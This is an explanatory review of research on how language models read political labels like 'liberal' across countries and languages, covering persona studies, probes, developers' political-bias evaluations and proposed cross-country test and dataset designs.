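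The newer models were GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model; Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download; and JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The table shows how well each scale agreed with expert surveys, averaged over the eight election years with expert placements. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a model's scale puts two random parties in the same order as the experts, using the same arcsine formula used for self-placement and social views.

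| Model | Average correlation with experts | Approximate chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.877 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.844 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, in the original study | 0.772 | 78% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.755 | 77% |

Many of these pairs are easy, since it takes little knowledge of Europe to put a communist party to the left of a nationalist one. The parties' names often help too. A model could place the "Sozialdemokratische Partei Österreichs" largely from its name, although a model that relied on literal meaning would misplace Denmark's Venstre ("Left"), a centre-right party. Denney and DiGiuseppe report the correlations by year rather than by country. JEV's were stable, between 0.86 and 0.89, but a model could reach such a figure across Europe while misplacing most of the parties in one small country.

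The models may also have memorised the answers, because the expert placements were public before their training. Denney and DiGiuseppe looked for signs of this by comparing JEV's scale with a measure based on party manifestos. The correlation was 0.62 for parties that the experts had placed in a given year and 0.47 for those they had not. Memorisation could explain this gap, but about 80% of the missing placements (774 of 966) were in countries that the experts did not cover that year, and a model that was less accurate about those countries would show the same gap.

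Whether a model has memorized a party's survey score or inferred the party's position from other texts matters for label resolution, though not for many other purposes. A memorized score for the FDP is attached to the party's name, so the model may not use it when the prompt contains only the word "liberal".

Another replication gave the models labels without definitions. Denney and DiGiuseppe had them rate 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos, published by the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats between 1987 and 2010. The models rated social policy from "liberal" to "conservative" and economic policy from "left" to "right". When averaged over each manifesto, the three models' scores correlated with expert coding at 0.92 to 0.95 for social policy and 0.97 to 0.98 for economic policy.

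The models had no difficulty with "liberal" here, even though one of the parties has the word in its name. But the question limited the word to social policy, on which British and American usage largely agree. Averaging over hundreds of sentences also hides many individual mistakes, and 18 manifestos from three parties are a small sample. A harder test would be to ask models which sentences are liberal on the economy, since a British reader might reasonably apply the word to support for either free trade or the welfare state.

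### Political personas in 14 languages

A persona prompt usually gives the model a political label without specifying the opinions that go with it. In their 14-language compass test, Debevc and colleagues gave eight models five political personas (Libertarian Left, Libertarian Right, Authoritarian Left, Authoritarian Right and Centrist). The arrangement of the personas usually stayed the same across languages. A Libertarian Left persona stayed closer to the libertarian left than to the authoritarian right in every language.

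Debevc and colleagues think it more likely that a model uses one political map for all languages than that it builds a new one for each, and that translation and each language's conventions shift the results by a fraction of a point. Weeber and colleagues' finding that training on English texts changed a model's opinions in five languages also fits this idea.

A shared map does not by itself mean that a model misreads labels. Someone who speaks both English and German may have a single mental map of politics and still place "liberal" differently on it when talking about Texas than when talking about Bavaria. These personas cannot show where a model places each label in different countries, because they had no nationality and names such as "Libertarian Left" already give a position on both axes. About half of the prompts also spelled out the persona's economic and social principles, so the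 model had little need to infer them from the label.

The results are more informative about bundling. Debevc and colleagues measured how often a model's answers leaned in the direction its persona called for, where chance would give 50%. For the Authoritarian Left, the seven larger models averaged 74% on economic questions but only 48% on social ones. In effect, the models played an authoritarian leftist as a leftist with no clear position on authority. Gemma 3 27B did best, but it still reached only 53% on social questions, compared with 89% on economic ones.

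This combination of views is rare among American politicians but common elsewhere. Much of the Chinese left holds similar views, as do the older citizens of post-communist countries whom Pop-Eleches and Tucker call left-authoritarian. A researcher who asks a model to play such a person may therefore get convincing economic opinions but the wrong social ones. The cause is unclear. The training data may include few texts by people with these views, or safety training may discourage authoritarian answers. But Debevc and colleagues describe the failure as specific to this persona, so a general tendency to avoid authoritarian answers probably doesn't fully explain it.

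Asking Gemma 3 27B to play a centrist seems to have made its usual opinions milder without moving them far toward the centre. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 21% of economic statements instead of 61%, but 64% of its economic answers still leaned left, compared with 71% without a persona. The share of libertarian answers on social questions hardly changed. Such a persona is a poor guide to centrist voters in a particular country, where the centre may be well to the right of the model's usual positions.

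### Argentine and Spanish voters

Labels that belong to a single country are less ambiguous. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had five models take the compass test as five kinds of Argentine, in English, Spanish and French:

- **Peronista:** a supporter of the broad movement that Juan Perón founded in the 1940s.
- **Kirchnerista:** a supporter of that movement's left wing, led by Néstor and later Cristina Kirchner.
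- **Macrista:** a supporter of the centre-right former president Mauricio Macri.
- **Radical:** a supporter of the Radical Civic Union, an old and mostly moderate party.
- **Libertario:** a libertarian, the camp to which Javier Milei belongs.

Changing the language shifted the models by different amounts with a persona than without one, which suggests that a persona does not simply move a model to another point on the map. Without a persona, Qwen-2.5 showed no robust differences between languages. With one, it showed robust differences between Spanish and English for two of the five personas, and for four when comparisons with French were included. Mistral Large did the opposite, showing robust differences without a persona but no corresponding ones when it played an Argentine.

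The labels themselves may be responsible. In English or French, "radical" suggests an extremist, while in Argentina it ordinarily means a supporter of a party founded in 1891. "Peronist" will also appear in different kinds of text in each language. This is only a guess, because the models' general sensitivity to language could interact with a persona in other ways.

These results are compatible with the stable arrangement that Debevc and colleagues found, because their personas sat in different corners of the compass, where a shift of about a point cannot change the order. The Argentine comparison is also between languages, so it measures consistency. When answering as a Peronist, a model could give the same answers in all three languages and still not resemble actual Peronists in Buenos Aires.

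In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to play 791 personas, each with a short biography and a set of moral or cultural values but no ideological label. They asked each persona to place itself between left and right in Spanish politics on a scale from 1 to 10, a question that Spain's public polling institute, the CIS, also asks real respondents. Personas who valued care and equality placed themselves further left, and those who valued authority and loyalty further right, as in surveys of real people.

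The personas then judged 1,075 anonymised posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Each post appeared once without an author and once under each leader's name, so any change in judgement had to come from the name. The model was not given a persona's left-right position while judging. Left-wing personas marked posts down least under the name of the Socialist Pedro Sánchez and most under that of Santiago Abascal, leader of the radical-right party Vox. Right-wing personas marked posts down least under the name of Alberto Núñez Feijóo, of the centre-right People's Party, and most under that of Sánchez.

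Yeste and colleagues compared these rankings with 48 monthly CIS surveys from 2022 to 2026. The left, centre and right personas each ranked the leaders in the same order as the matching group of Spaniards. This is good evidence that the model connects "left" and "right" in Spain with the correct politicians. But Spain is a fairly easy case, because its left is both more redistributive and more socially liberal than its right. A model with only an American idea of left and right would probably have produced the same order. Slovakia, where the left is often more traditional than the right, would be a better test.

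The match held in every survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, but weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025. Interpreting a label correctly therefore depends on the date as well as the country. A model whose training texts about American politics were all written before 2016 would not reflect Donald Trump's effect on the word "conservative".

### What models assume when nobody names a country

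People rarely mention their country when they ask a chatbot something. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested what models assume when the country is missing, using 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They translated the questions into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places, 2,156 in all. The questions are about facts rather than political labels, so the results can only suggest how a model would read "liberal".

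For each language other than English, the researchers calculated

American bias = observed share of American answers − expected share

The expected share allows for American answers that are also correct elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, for example, so "21" is a correct answer to a question in Indonesian. Across 32 models, the American answer appeared 50% of the time, compared with an expected 26%, so the average bias was 0.24. Grok 4 was the most biased model, at 0.42, while Falcon 3 was close to zero.

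The 50% includes every response that contains the American answer, and many of these also contain the local answer. The table separates the different cases and leaves out coincidences.

| What the model did | Example | Average share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the local answer and added the American one | In Korean, listed the country codes of Korea, the United States and Japan | 17.5% |
| Chose an answer that fits the United States and only some places with that language | In Spanish, gave 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number | 8.7% |
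| Gave only the American answer | In French, dated "the constitution" to 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Used the United States as a comparison | In Spanish, compared Spanish verbs with English ones | 1.4% |

When a German asks what liberals believe, it could help to add that the word means something else in the United States. But a model that plays a liberal voter, or tags a text as liberal, has to use one meaning, usually without indicating which. The 15% of responses in the second and third rows are therefore a better guide to the risk in such tasks than the 50%.

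Training open models to follow instructions strengthened their American bias in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested. The tuned models also listed more possible answers per question than the originals, and the increase in answers was closely correlated with the increase in bias (0.95). The tuned models seem to cover several countries as a way of being helpful, and the United States is usually one of them.

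The bias also depended on the subject. It was between 0.23 and 0.30 for questions about the state, the country and language, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture. Political labels are closer to the first group, so the bias in how models treat them is probably higher than 0.07.

Even when a model does not default to the United States, the language of a prompt does not determine which country it answers for. In English, answers for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were underrepresented. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Places with more speakers were generally better represented, with diminishing returns. Ten times as many speakers raised a place's score by about 0.19, on a measure where 1 means fair representation.

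An Australian who asks in English about "a liberal voter" will therefore probably get an answer about an American, and a Honduran who asks in Spanish may get one about someone from Spain or Mexico. The second answer would be particularly misleading because Honduras has its own Liberal Party with an unusual history.

Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but models still make some mistakes. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added a line such as "Locale: Mexico", American answers made up a larger share of the errors of more accurate models (a correlation of 0.64 among models with more than 70% accuracy). Better models may therefore misread a label less often while still tending to give it its American meaning when they do.

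### Linear probes for two parliaments

Researchers can also look for political information inside a model before it has written anything. As a model processes a text, it turns each word into long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these come from attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from the activations:

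predicted score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + ...

The researcher chooses the weights using half of the examples, then checks the predictions on the other half. If the predictions are good, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used probes to compare American and European politicians in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a statement by a named politician, described only as a politician "in the United States" or "in the European Parliament". The probes then predicted each politician's left-right position. The table gives the rank correlation between these predictions and positions estimated from voting records, for the best attention head in each model.

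| Politicians | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–21 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congress, three terms from 1999 to 2005 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US Congress, with a prompt to spell the name backwards | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The European results may be poor because these politicians are less familiar to the models. Much of what people have written about them is not in English. How long ago they served does not explain the results, since American politicians from the same years were almost as easy to predict as recent ones. The last row supports the familiarity explanation. Even when the task had nothing to do with politics, American names alone revealed more than European names did in a political prompt, although the difference was tiny for LLaMA-3.1.

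The high American figures are less impressive than they look, because Congress has two parties that barely overlap. Suppose a probe has learned only which party each politician belongs to, and orders the members of each party at random. With k groups of equal size that do not overlap, the expected rank correlation is

1 − 1/k²

For two parties this is 0.75, so most of a score of 0.85 could come from party membership. For seven groups, the number in the European Parliament at the time, it would be 0.98. The real European groups differ in size and overlap, so the ceiling is lower, but a probe that could identify each member's group would probably still score much higher than 0.42 to 0.67. Relative to what is possible, the models therefore seem to know even less about European politicians than the table suggests.

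Nourji also ranked all the attention heads in a model by how well they predicted political positions. The American and European rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Correlations with the ranking from the spelling task were lower, at 0.48 to 0.62, and correlations with randomly shuffled scores stayed below 0.25. The models seem to store information about ideology in largely the same heads for American and European politicians.

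That does not show that they use the same scale. Nourji trained separate probes for Americans and Europeans, and one head can encode two kinds of information. A more direct test would apply the weights learned from Congress to Europeans. If the weights placed FDP members next to the German Social Democrats, the model would be treating liberals in the American way. If the weights placed FDP members between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats, or to the right of both on economic questions, the shared location would do no harm.

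Probes also cannot show what happens when a model writes an answer. Nourji describes an experiment in which Zhang (2025) changed the activations of the same three models along an American liberal-conservative direction. This affected how the models detected bias, but the direction did not carry over to simulated voting. Even within American politics, the information a probe finds may influence one task without influencing another.

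### How an American persona changes other words

A persona can also change how a model relates words to one another. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told eight models to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican" and recorded how the models represented more than 9,000 common English words. They placed the words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or collective and individual, and measured how closely pairs of scales aligned, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite directions).

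Without a persona, words that Llama 3.1 8B associated with "liberal" were no more likely than other words to be associated with "good" (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, the correlation rose to 0.75. With the conservative persona, words close to "conservative" were close to "good", with a correlation of 0.79. This was the largest change, and it requires no knowledge of policy, only the knowledge that people tend to approve of their own side.

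Other changes were more political. For the liberal persona, "collective" was somewhat associated with "good" (0.29) and "strong" (0.35), while for the conservative persona it was almost unrelated to either. The eight models changed in similar ways, and the changes resembled the differences between simpler word models trained on liberal and conservative American news, podcasts and campaign emails. So the persona brings associations that match American partisan language.

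Many of these associations would be wrong for an FDP voter, who would probably not feel warmer towards the collective than a Christian Democrat does. Kozlowski and colleagues do not show that a model makes this mistake, because their prompts named both the country and the party. Their method would be a good way to test for it, by replacing the American persona with "a German liberal" and checking whether "collective" still moves towards "good".

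Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to recognise true statements and moral actions, using uncontroversial examples and no persona. When a model then played a liberal or a conservative, the same probes gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements. A probe that finds a left-right scale in a neutral prompt may therefore rate the same statement differently once the model adopts a persona.

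### A test that crosses label, country and language

Models seem able to place well-known parties, and they handle a label well when the prompt limits it to one subject. When the prompt names no country, they probably lean towards the American sense of the label. It is much less certain how well they read a label on its own when the prompt names a country, because none of these experiments keeps the label fixed while changing the country.

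A small test would be enough, using four labels ("liberal", "conservative", "left-wing" and "right-wing"), five countries (the United States, Germany, Australia, Japan and Slovakia) and four languages (English, German, Japanese and Slovak). Adding a version with no country gives 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 descriptions of a voter. With ten policy questions and five wordings of each, a model would give 4,800 answers. Every country has to appear in every language, including Germany in Japanese, to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the language.

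The same questions about a voter for a named party, such as the FDP, would serve as a check on knowledge. That adds 1,000 answers if the test uses one party per country. Comparing the two kinds of voter shows what has gone wrong:

| Position of "a German liberal" on the economy | Position of "an FDP voter" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the FDP in every language | Correct | The model resolves the label |
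| Close to the FDP only in German | Correct | The model relies on the language and neglects the stated country |
| Close to the US Democrats | Correct | The model knows the party but reads the label in the American sense |
| Close to the US Democrats | Also close to the Democrats | The model does not know the party |

To score the answers, local specialists would place the relevant parties on the same questions. For a label with an obvious local party, one could then calculate

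resolution = (model − American position) / (local position − American position)

The score is 0 if the model uses the American meaning and 1 if it uses the local one. Suppose specialists place the Democrats at 3 and the FDP at 8 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and the model places "a German liberal" at 4.5. The score is (4.5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.3, so the model's placement is less than a third of the way from the American meaning to the German one.

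The formula becomes unreliable when the two positions are close together, because it divides by a number close to zero. For Japan, it would be better to ask the model whether a liberal wants to revise the constitution and compare its answer with those of local specialists. Specialists in different countries may also use the scale differently, so they should all rate the same few invented parties as well.

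In German, "liberal" can also mean tolerant, which makes a score of 0.5 ambiguous. The model could be describing a free-market liberal half of the time and a tolerant Green voter the other half, which would fairly reflect German usage. Or it could always be describing someone halfway between the two, whom few Germans would recognise as either kind of liberal. To tell which, the researcher would have to look at the individual answers, and ideally compare them with those of Germans who call themselves liberal.

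## Developers' own evaluations and the country they assume

Companies that build chatbots also test them for political bias, and their tests can matter more than academic ones because a company can retrain a model that does badly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe two such tests. In both, the model responds to ordinary requests instead of a questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test, and a language model grades the responses.

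| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Names for the two sides | Liberal and conservative | Opposing perspectives, for example Democratic and Republican |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models | 94% and 95% even-handedness for two Claude models |
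| Countries other than the United States | Same kinds of bias, according to early results | Not assessed |

### Slanted questions and paired requests

OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. It wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". In the border questions, the charged liberal user complains of "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative user says the country is "being invaded". The grader then checks each response for five faults:

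- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for the older models GPT-4o and o3 were 0.107 and 0.138. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

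Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests that ask a model to argue opposite sides of the same topic. There are 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays and humorous stories. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other. The grader also records refusals and whether a response acknowledges opposing views. Anthropic's published example contrasts Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes the pairs in terms of left and right.

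GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one had not done what the user asked. These checks make it less likely that Claude favoured Anthropic's models, but both graders may have learned the same American idea of a balanced answer.

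The paired method has one clear advantage outside the United States. The grader compares two responses without having to identify which side is "left" or "liberal", so the American assumptions are mostly in the choice of topics and positions. Someone could write pairs about Dutch politics and keep much the same grading instructions. OpenAI's grader, by contrast, has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, and that differs between countries.

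In training, Anthropic has also rewarded Claude for, among other traits, answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Those labels cover both main sides of politics in the United States. In Germany, many people would call a model neither conservative nor liberal even if it agreed with the Social Democrats on every issue. Anthropic says that it regularly revises these traits.

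### OpenAI's claim about other regions

OpenAI says it began with American English and that, in early results, "the primary axes of bias are consistent across regions". It concludes that its framework probably works globally, but it names no regions or languages and gives no scores for them.

The "axes" in this claim are the five faults, not economic and social scales. That makes the claim more plausible, since a chatbot can dismiss a user's opinion or push its own in any country. It also makes the claim weaker, because a model can have the same common faults in two countries but be much more biased in one of them. A model that scored 0.05 in the United States and 0.20 in Brazil would be four times as biased in Brazil, but its axes would still be consistent if its most common fault in both countries was giving its own opinion. The claim could also be true even if "liberal" and "conservative"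 didn't describe the two sides of Brazilian politics, or if the 100 topics didn't include the main Brazilian disputes.

Anthropic says its evaluation focused mainly on current American politics and did not assess how its models perform in other countries.

### Newer scores

A year later, OpenAI still referred readers to the same evaluation, and its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, contains no new bias scores. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave newer scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both companies planned election features for Brazil, where "liberal" usually has its economic meaning, but neither announcement includes a bias score for Brazilian politics.

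Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the same number of pairs, topics and tasks. Without the instructions Claude usually receives before a conversation, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, failures fell from about 69 to 23. Most of the improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user of a position. The card's discussion of political bias does not mention any country.

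The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports that three newer Claude models scored 99% for even-handedness in October. It found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. Scores this high leave little room for improvement on American topics, so adding other countries would probably reveal more than running the same test again.

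Other developers describe similar aims. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, quote Google's aim that its tools be "reliable, neutral, and offer a range of perspectives" on political questions. They compared company policies but did not test how well the policies work.

### A newspaper's test with different results

The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions in 2026 and found that most leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's earlier results for the four developers in both tests.

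| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The developers are in the same order in both columns, although the models are different versions and the top three are only a point apart in Anthropic's test. The scores differ because the tests measure different things. A model may write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but still argue against it when asked about it directly.

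OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias, which looks even harder to reconcile with the newspaper's estimate. Most of those responses had nothing to do with politics, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude concern politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be only 0.17% of the political ones (0.01 / 5.75). Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in what each tester counts as bias. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the models OpenAI tested.

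The Post's idea of "left" is American too. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, and The Decoder notes that most Americans support it. The same answer would be unremarkable in Germany, whose constitution has banned the death penalty since 1949. When researchers compared six models with Swedish parties, most usually ended up near the middle, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

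### "Ideological neutrality" in American government contracts

The US government has its own definition of political bias for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires these models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Neutral models must be "nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and refers to policies meant to help under-represented groups.

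DEI is the only dogma the order names, and the order does not define "partisan". Its description of DEI includes critical race theory, systemic racism and "transgenderism", all concepts that American conservatives often attack. American terms are natural in a rule for American agencies, but they would not help a German official judge answers about German politics.

That December, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the definition of neutrality without the words "such as DEI", which makes the definition less tied to one dispute but also vaguer. Agencies that want more evidence can ask a vendor for the results and methods of its bias tests. The guidance's example, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", closely resembles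 the method Anthropic had published a month earlier.

Agencies may also ask about training outside the United States and about changes made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that adapted its model to German law might therefore have to disclose this to an American agency, although the guidance does not forbid such changes. Agencies will sometimes need benchmarks in several languages, but the guidance does not mention other countries' politics. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its contracting staff in May 2026. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

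China instead requires a particular political commitment. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A model that argued equally well for one-party and multiparty rule would do well on a paired test but could easily break the Chinese rule.

### The case for starting with one country

Developers have good reasons to begin with the United States, including political and legal demand. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that the right accuses AI companies of bias against conservative views. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggests that the federal order probably led to such tests. But Anthropic says it has reported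 assessments of political bias since February 2025, five months before the order, so the order cannot be the only reason.

Companies also have plenty of American data. Anthropic's figure of 5.75% came from a sample of 250,000 conversations, and a sample like that can show which issues users raise. This could help in weighting the test, which gives every pair the same weight. Anthropic says an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public. The same analysis should be possible in any country with enough users, so the availability of data is a better reason to test the United States first than to test only the United States.

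The strongest reason is that American politics fits a paired test unusually well. Two parties dominate, they publish opposing positions on most major issues, and economic and social views go together more closely than in any other country that Ibrahim and colleagues could test. With n parties, the number of possible pairs on each topic is

n × (n − 1) / 2

Comparing two parties on 150 topics and nine tasks takes 1,350 pairs of prompts. Comparing each of the five groups in the German parliament elected in 2025 with every other would take ten times as many, or 13,500. In practice the number could be much smaller, because one pair of prompts can cover a dispute in which several parties take each side. The extra work justifies starting with two-party politics, but it does not make tests for other countries impractical.

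### One pair in Germany and Japan

eWeek, in *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, gives an example of a pair. One user wants an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other wants an argument that it weakens healthcare. Democrats passed this law in 2010 to extend health insurance to more people, and Republicans have repeatedly tried to repeal it, so each request clearly represents one side of American politics. There are at least three ways to adapt the pair for Germany:

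| German version | Who would argue for it | Who would argue against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the request and keep the American law | US Democrats | US Republicans | A test of American politics in German |
| Ask about compulsory health insurance | All the main traditional parties | Hardly any major party | A comparison of a consensus with a fringe view |
| Ask about one public insurance system for everyone | Social Democrats, Greens, Left Party | Christian Democrats, FDP | A real German dispute |

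The second version is the most misleading because it looks like the closest equivalent. A model might write a better argument for compulsory insurance because its training data contains few good arguments by Germans against it. The grader would record political bias, although the model would not be favouring any main party over another.

The third version works well with Anthropic's method, since the grader only has to compare the two responses. It causes problems if the test's author keeps OpenAI's labels. Under the American scheme, support for a single public system would be the "liberal" position, but Germany's liberal party opposes it. A German writer asked for the "liberal charged" question might well attack compulsory contributions instead. The company would then have "liberal" scores from the two countries that describe opposite positions.

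Adapting the healthcare question to Japan takes more than changing the law it names. The country has had universal health insurance since 1961, mostly under conservative governments, and the main parties accept it. People do disagree about how much older patients should pay, but that dispute hardly separates the *hoshu* (conservative) camp from its traditional opponents. To test balance between those camps, a company would have to replace healthcare with a topic that is absent from the American parties' platforms, such as Article 9, the constitution's renunciation of war. One user would request an argument that revising the article would make Japan safer, and the other an argument that it would make Japan less safe.

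## Label designs that state their country or avoid the label

The row for the German who ticked "liberal" and rated the wealth-tax answer 2 out of 5 contains only "liberal, 2". Suppose he votes for the FDP, opposes a wealth tax, supports same-sex marriage and free trade, and wants less immigration. A dataset could describe him more informatively in at least five ways, shown here with invented figures.

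| Design | What the dataset stores | What it leaves out | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and original word | "liberal", in German, Germany, 2026 | Whether he means tolerant or free-market | None |
| Party choice | FDP, with expert scores of 8 on the economy and 3 on social questions | Where he disagrees with his party | One |
| Separate issues | Against a wealth tax, for same-sex marriage, for free trade, for less immigration | What he calls himself | About a dozen |
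| Anchoring vignettes | Himself at 5, an invented leftist at 2, an invented rightist at 7 | The policies behind his 5 | Two |
| Shared item bank | +0.74 on the economy, 0.0 on social questions | The opposing views behind the 0.0 | A dozen or more |

### Country, language and original word

The easiest design is to keep information that researchers usually have already: the exact question, the answer in the rater's own language, the country and the date. Any English translation goes in a separate column. An analyst can then estimate what "liberal" predicts in each country and correct the translation if it is wrong. Readers of the paper on the pooled American and German ratings can't do this.

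Scores for language models need the same columns, because the language of a test can change the scores. A dataset could also store a margin of error, such as the variation over four runs that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report for each model.

This design records the ambiguity of the German word but doesn't resolve it, and it doesn't help with countries that have too few raters for a separate estimate.

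### Party choice converted through expert surveys

A researcher can avoid the word "liberal" by asking raters which party they voted for. The researcher records the election and looks up the party's economic and social scores in an expert survey from about the same time.

Parties can change faster than expert surveys are updated. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, used the 2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey to sort parties from seven European countries into left, centre and right. Some Polish parties had since formed coalitions that had no score, so the researchers averaged the member parties' scores. A plain average gives a small party as much weight as a large one. If a party with 25% of the vote scores 3 and its partner with 5% scores 7, the plain average is 5, but the average weighted by votes is about 3.7.

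Many raters also have no party to report because they don't vote or aren't citizens of the country they live in, and others vote tactically. Even Ibrahim and colleagues' dataset has a left-right placement of the party voted for from only 114,507 people in 38 countries, about a tenth of its respondents. The European Social Survey and the Asian Barometer ask how close people feel to a party only if they have already named one, so an analyst who uses that question alone will drop everyone else.

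### Positions on separate issues

Asking about policies removes the need to interpret "liberal", but someone still has to choose and group the issues. Ceron and colleagues built ProbVAA, a dataset of 239 statements from voting advice applications in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. They used eight policy areas from the Swiss application Smartvote, which were later also used to classify models' training data. Three annotators marked whether agreeing with each statement meant supporting or opposing a policy, and the dataset used the majority judgment as the label. This process produced labels for 193 statements.

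The annotators agreed most on migration, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, and least on law and order, at 0.58. Kappa was 0.78 for "liberal economic policy" and 0.73 for "liberal society", so they had little trouble with "liberal" once it was attached to a policy. The answers from the larger models in the test, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2, supported a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order and, more moderately, a liberal economic policy. The separate scores made this mixture visible, whereas a single label would have hidden it.

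A single question about an issue is a noisy measure, even for people. Ceron and colleagues asked six students to answer 50 statements and then negated versions of the same statements. A perfectly consistent person would reverse every answer, which gives a kappa of −1, but the students averaged −0.69. A form for raters therefore needs several questions per area, and even two per area makes 16 questions across eight areas. The wording also needs to be balanced. Left-wing and centrist parties agreed with the statements more often than right-wing parties did, so someone who agreed with every statement would look left of centre.

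ProbVAA also covers only European disputes. A Korean version would need an area for policy towards North Korea. Scores are harder to compare between countries once each country has its own areas.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to improve the questions themselves. They object that the Political Compass Test has little documentation and some loaded statements, and they prefer questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers have tested and used for decades. They label every statement as left or right and as economic or cultural, then calculate

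score for a side = share of answers agreeing with its statements − share disagreeing

bias = (score for the right − score for the left) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a score of 0.4. It agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, for a score of −0.2. Its bias is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

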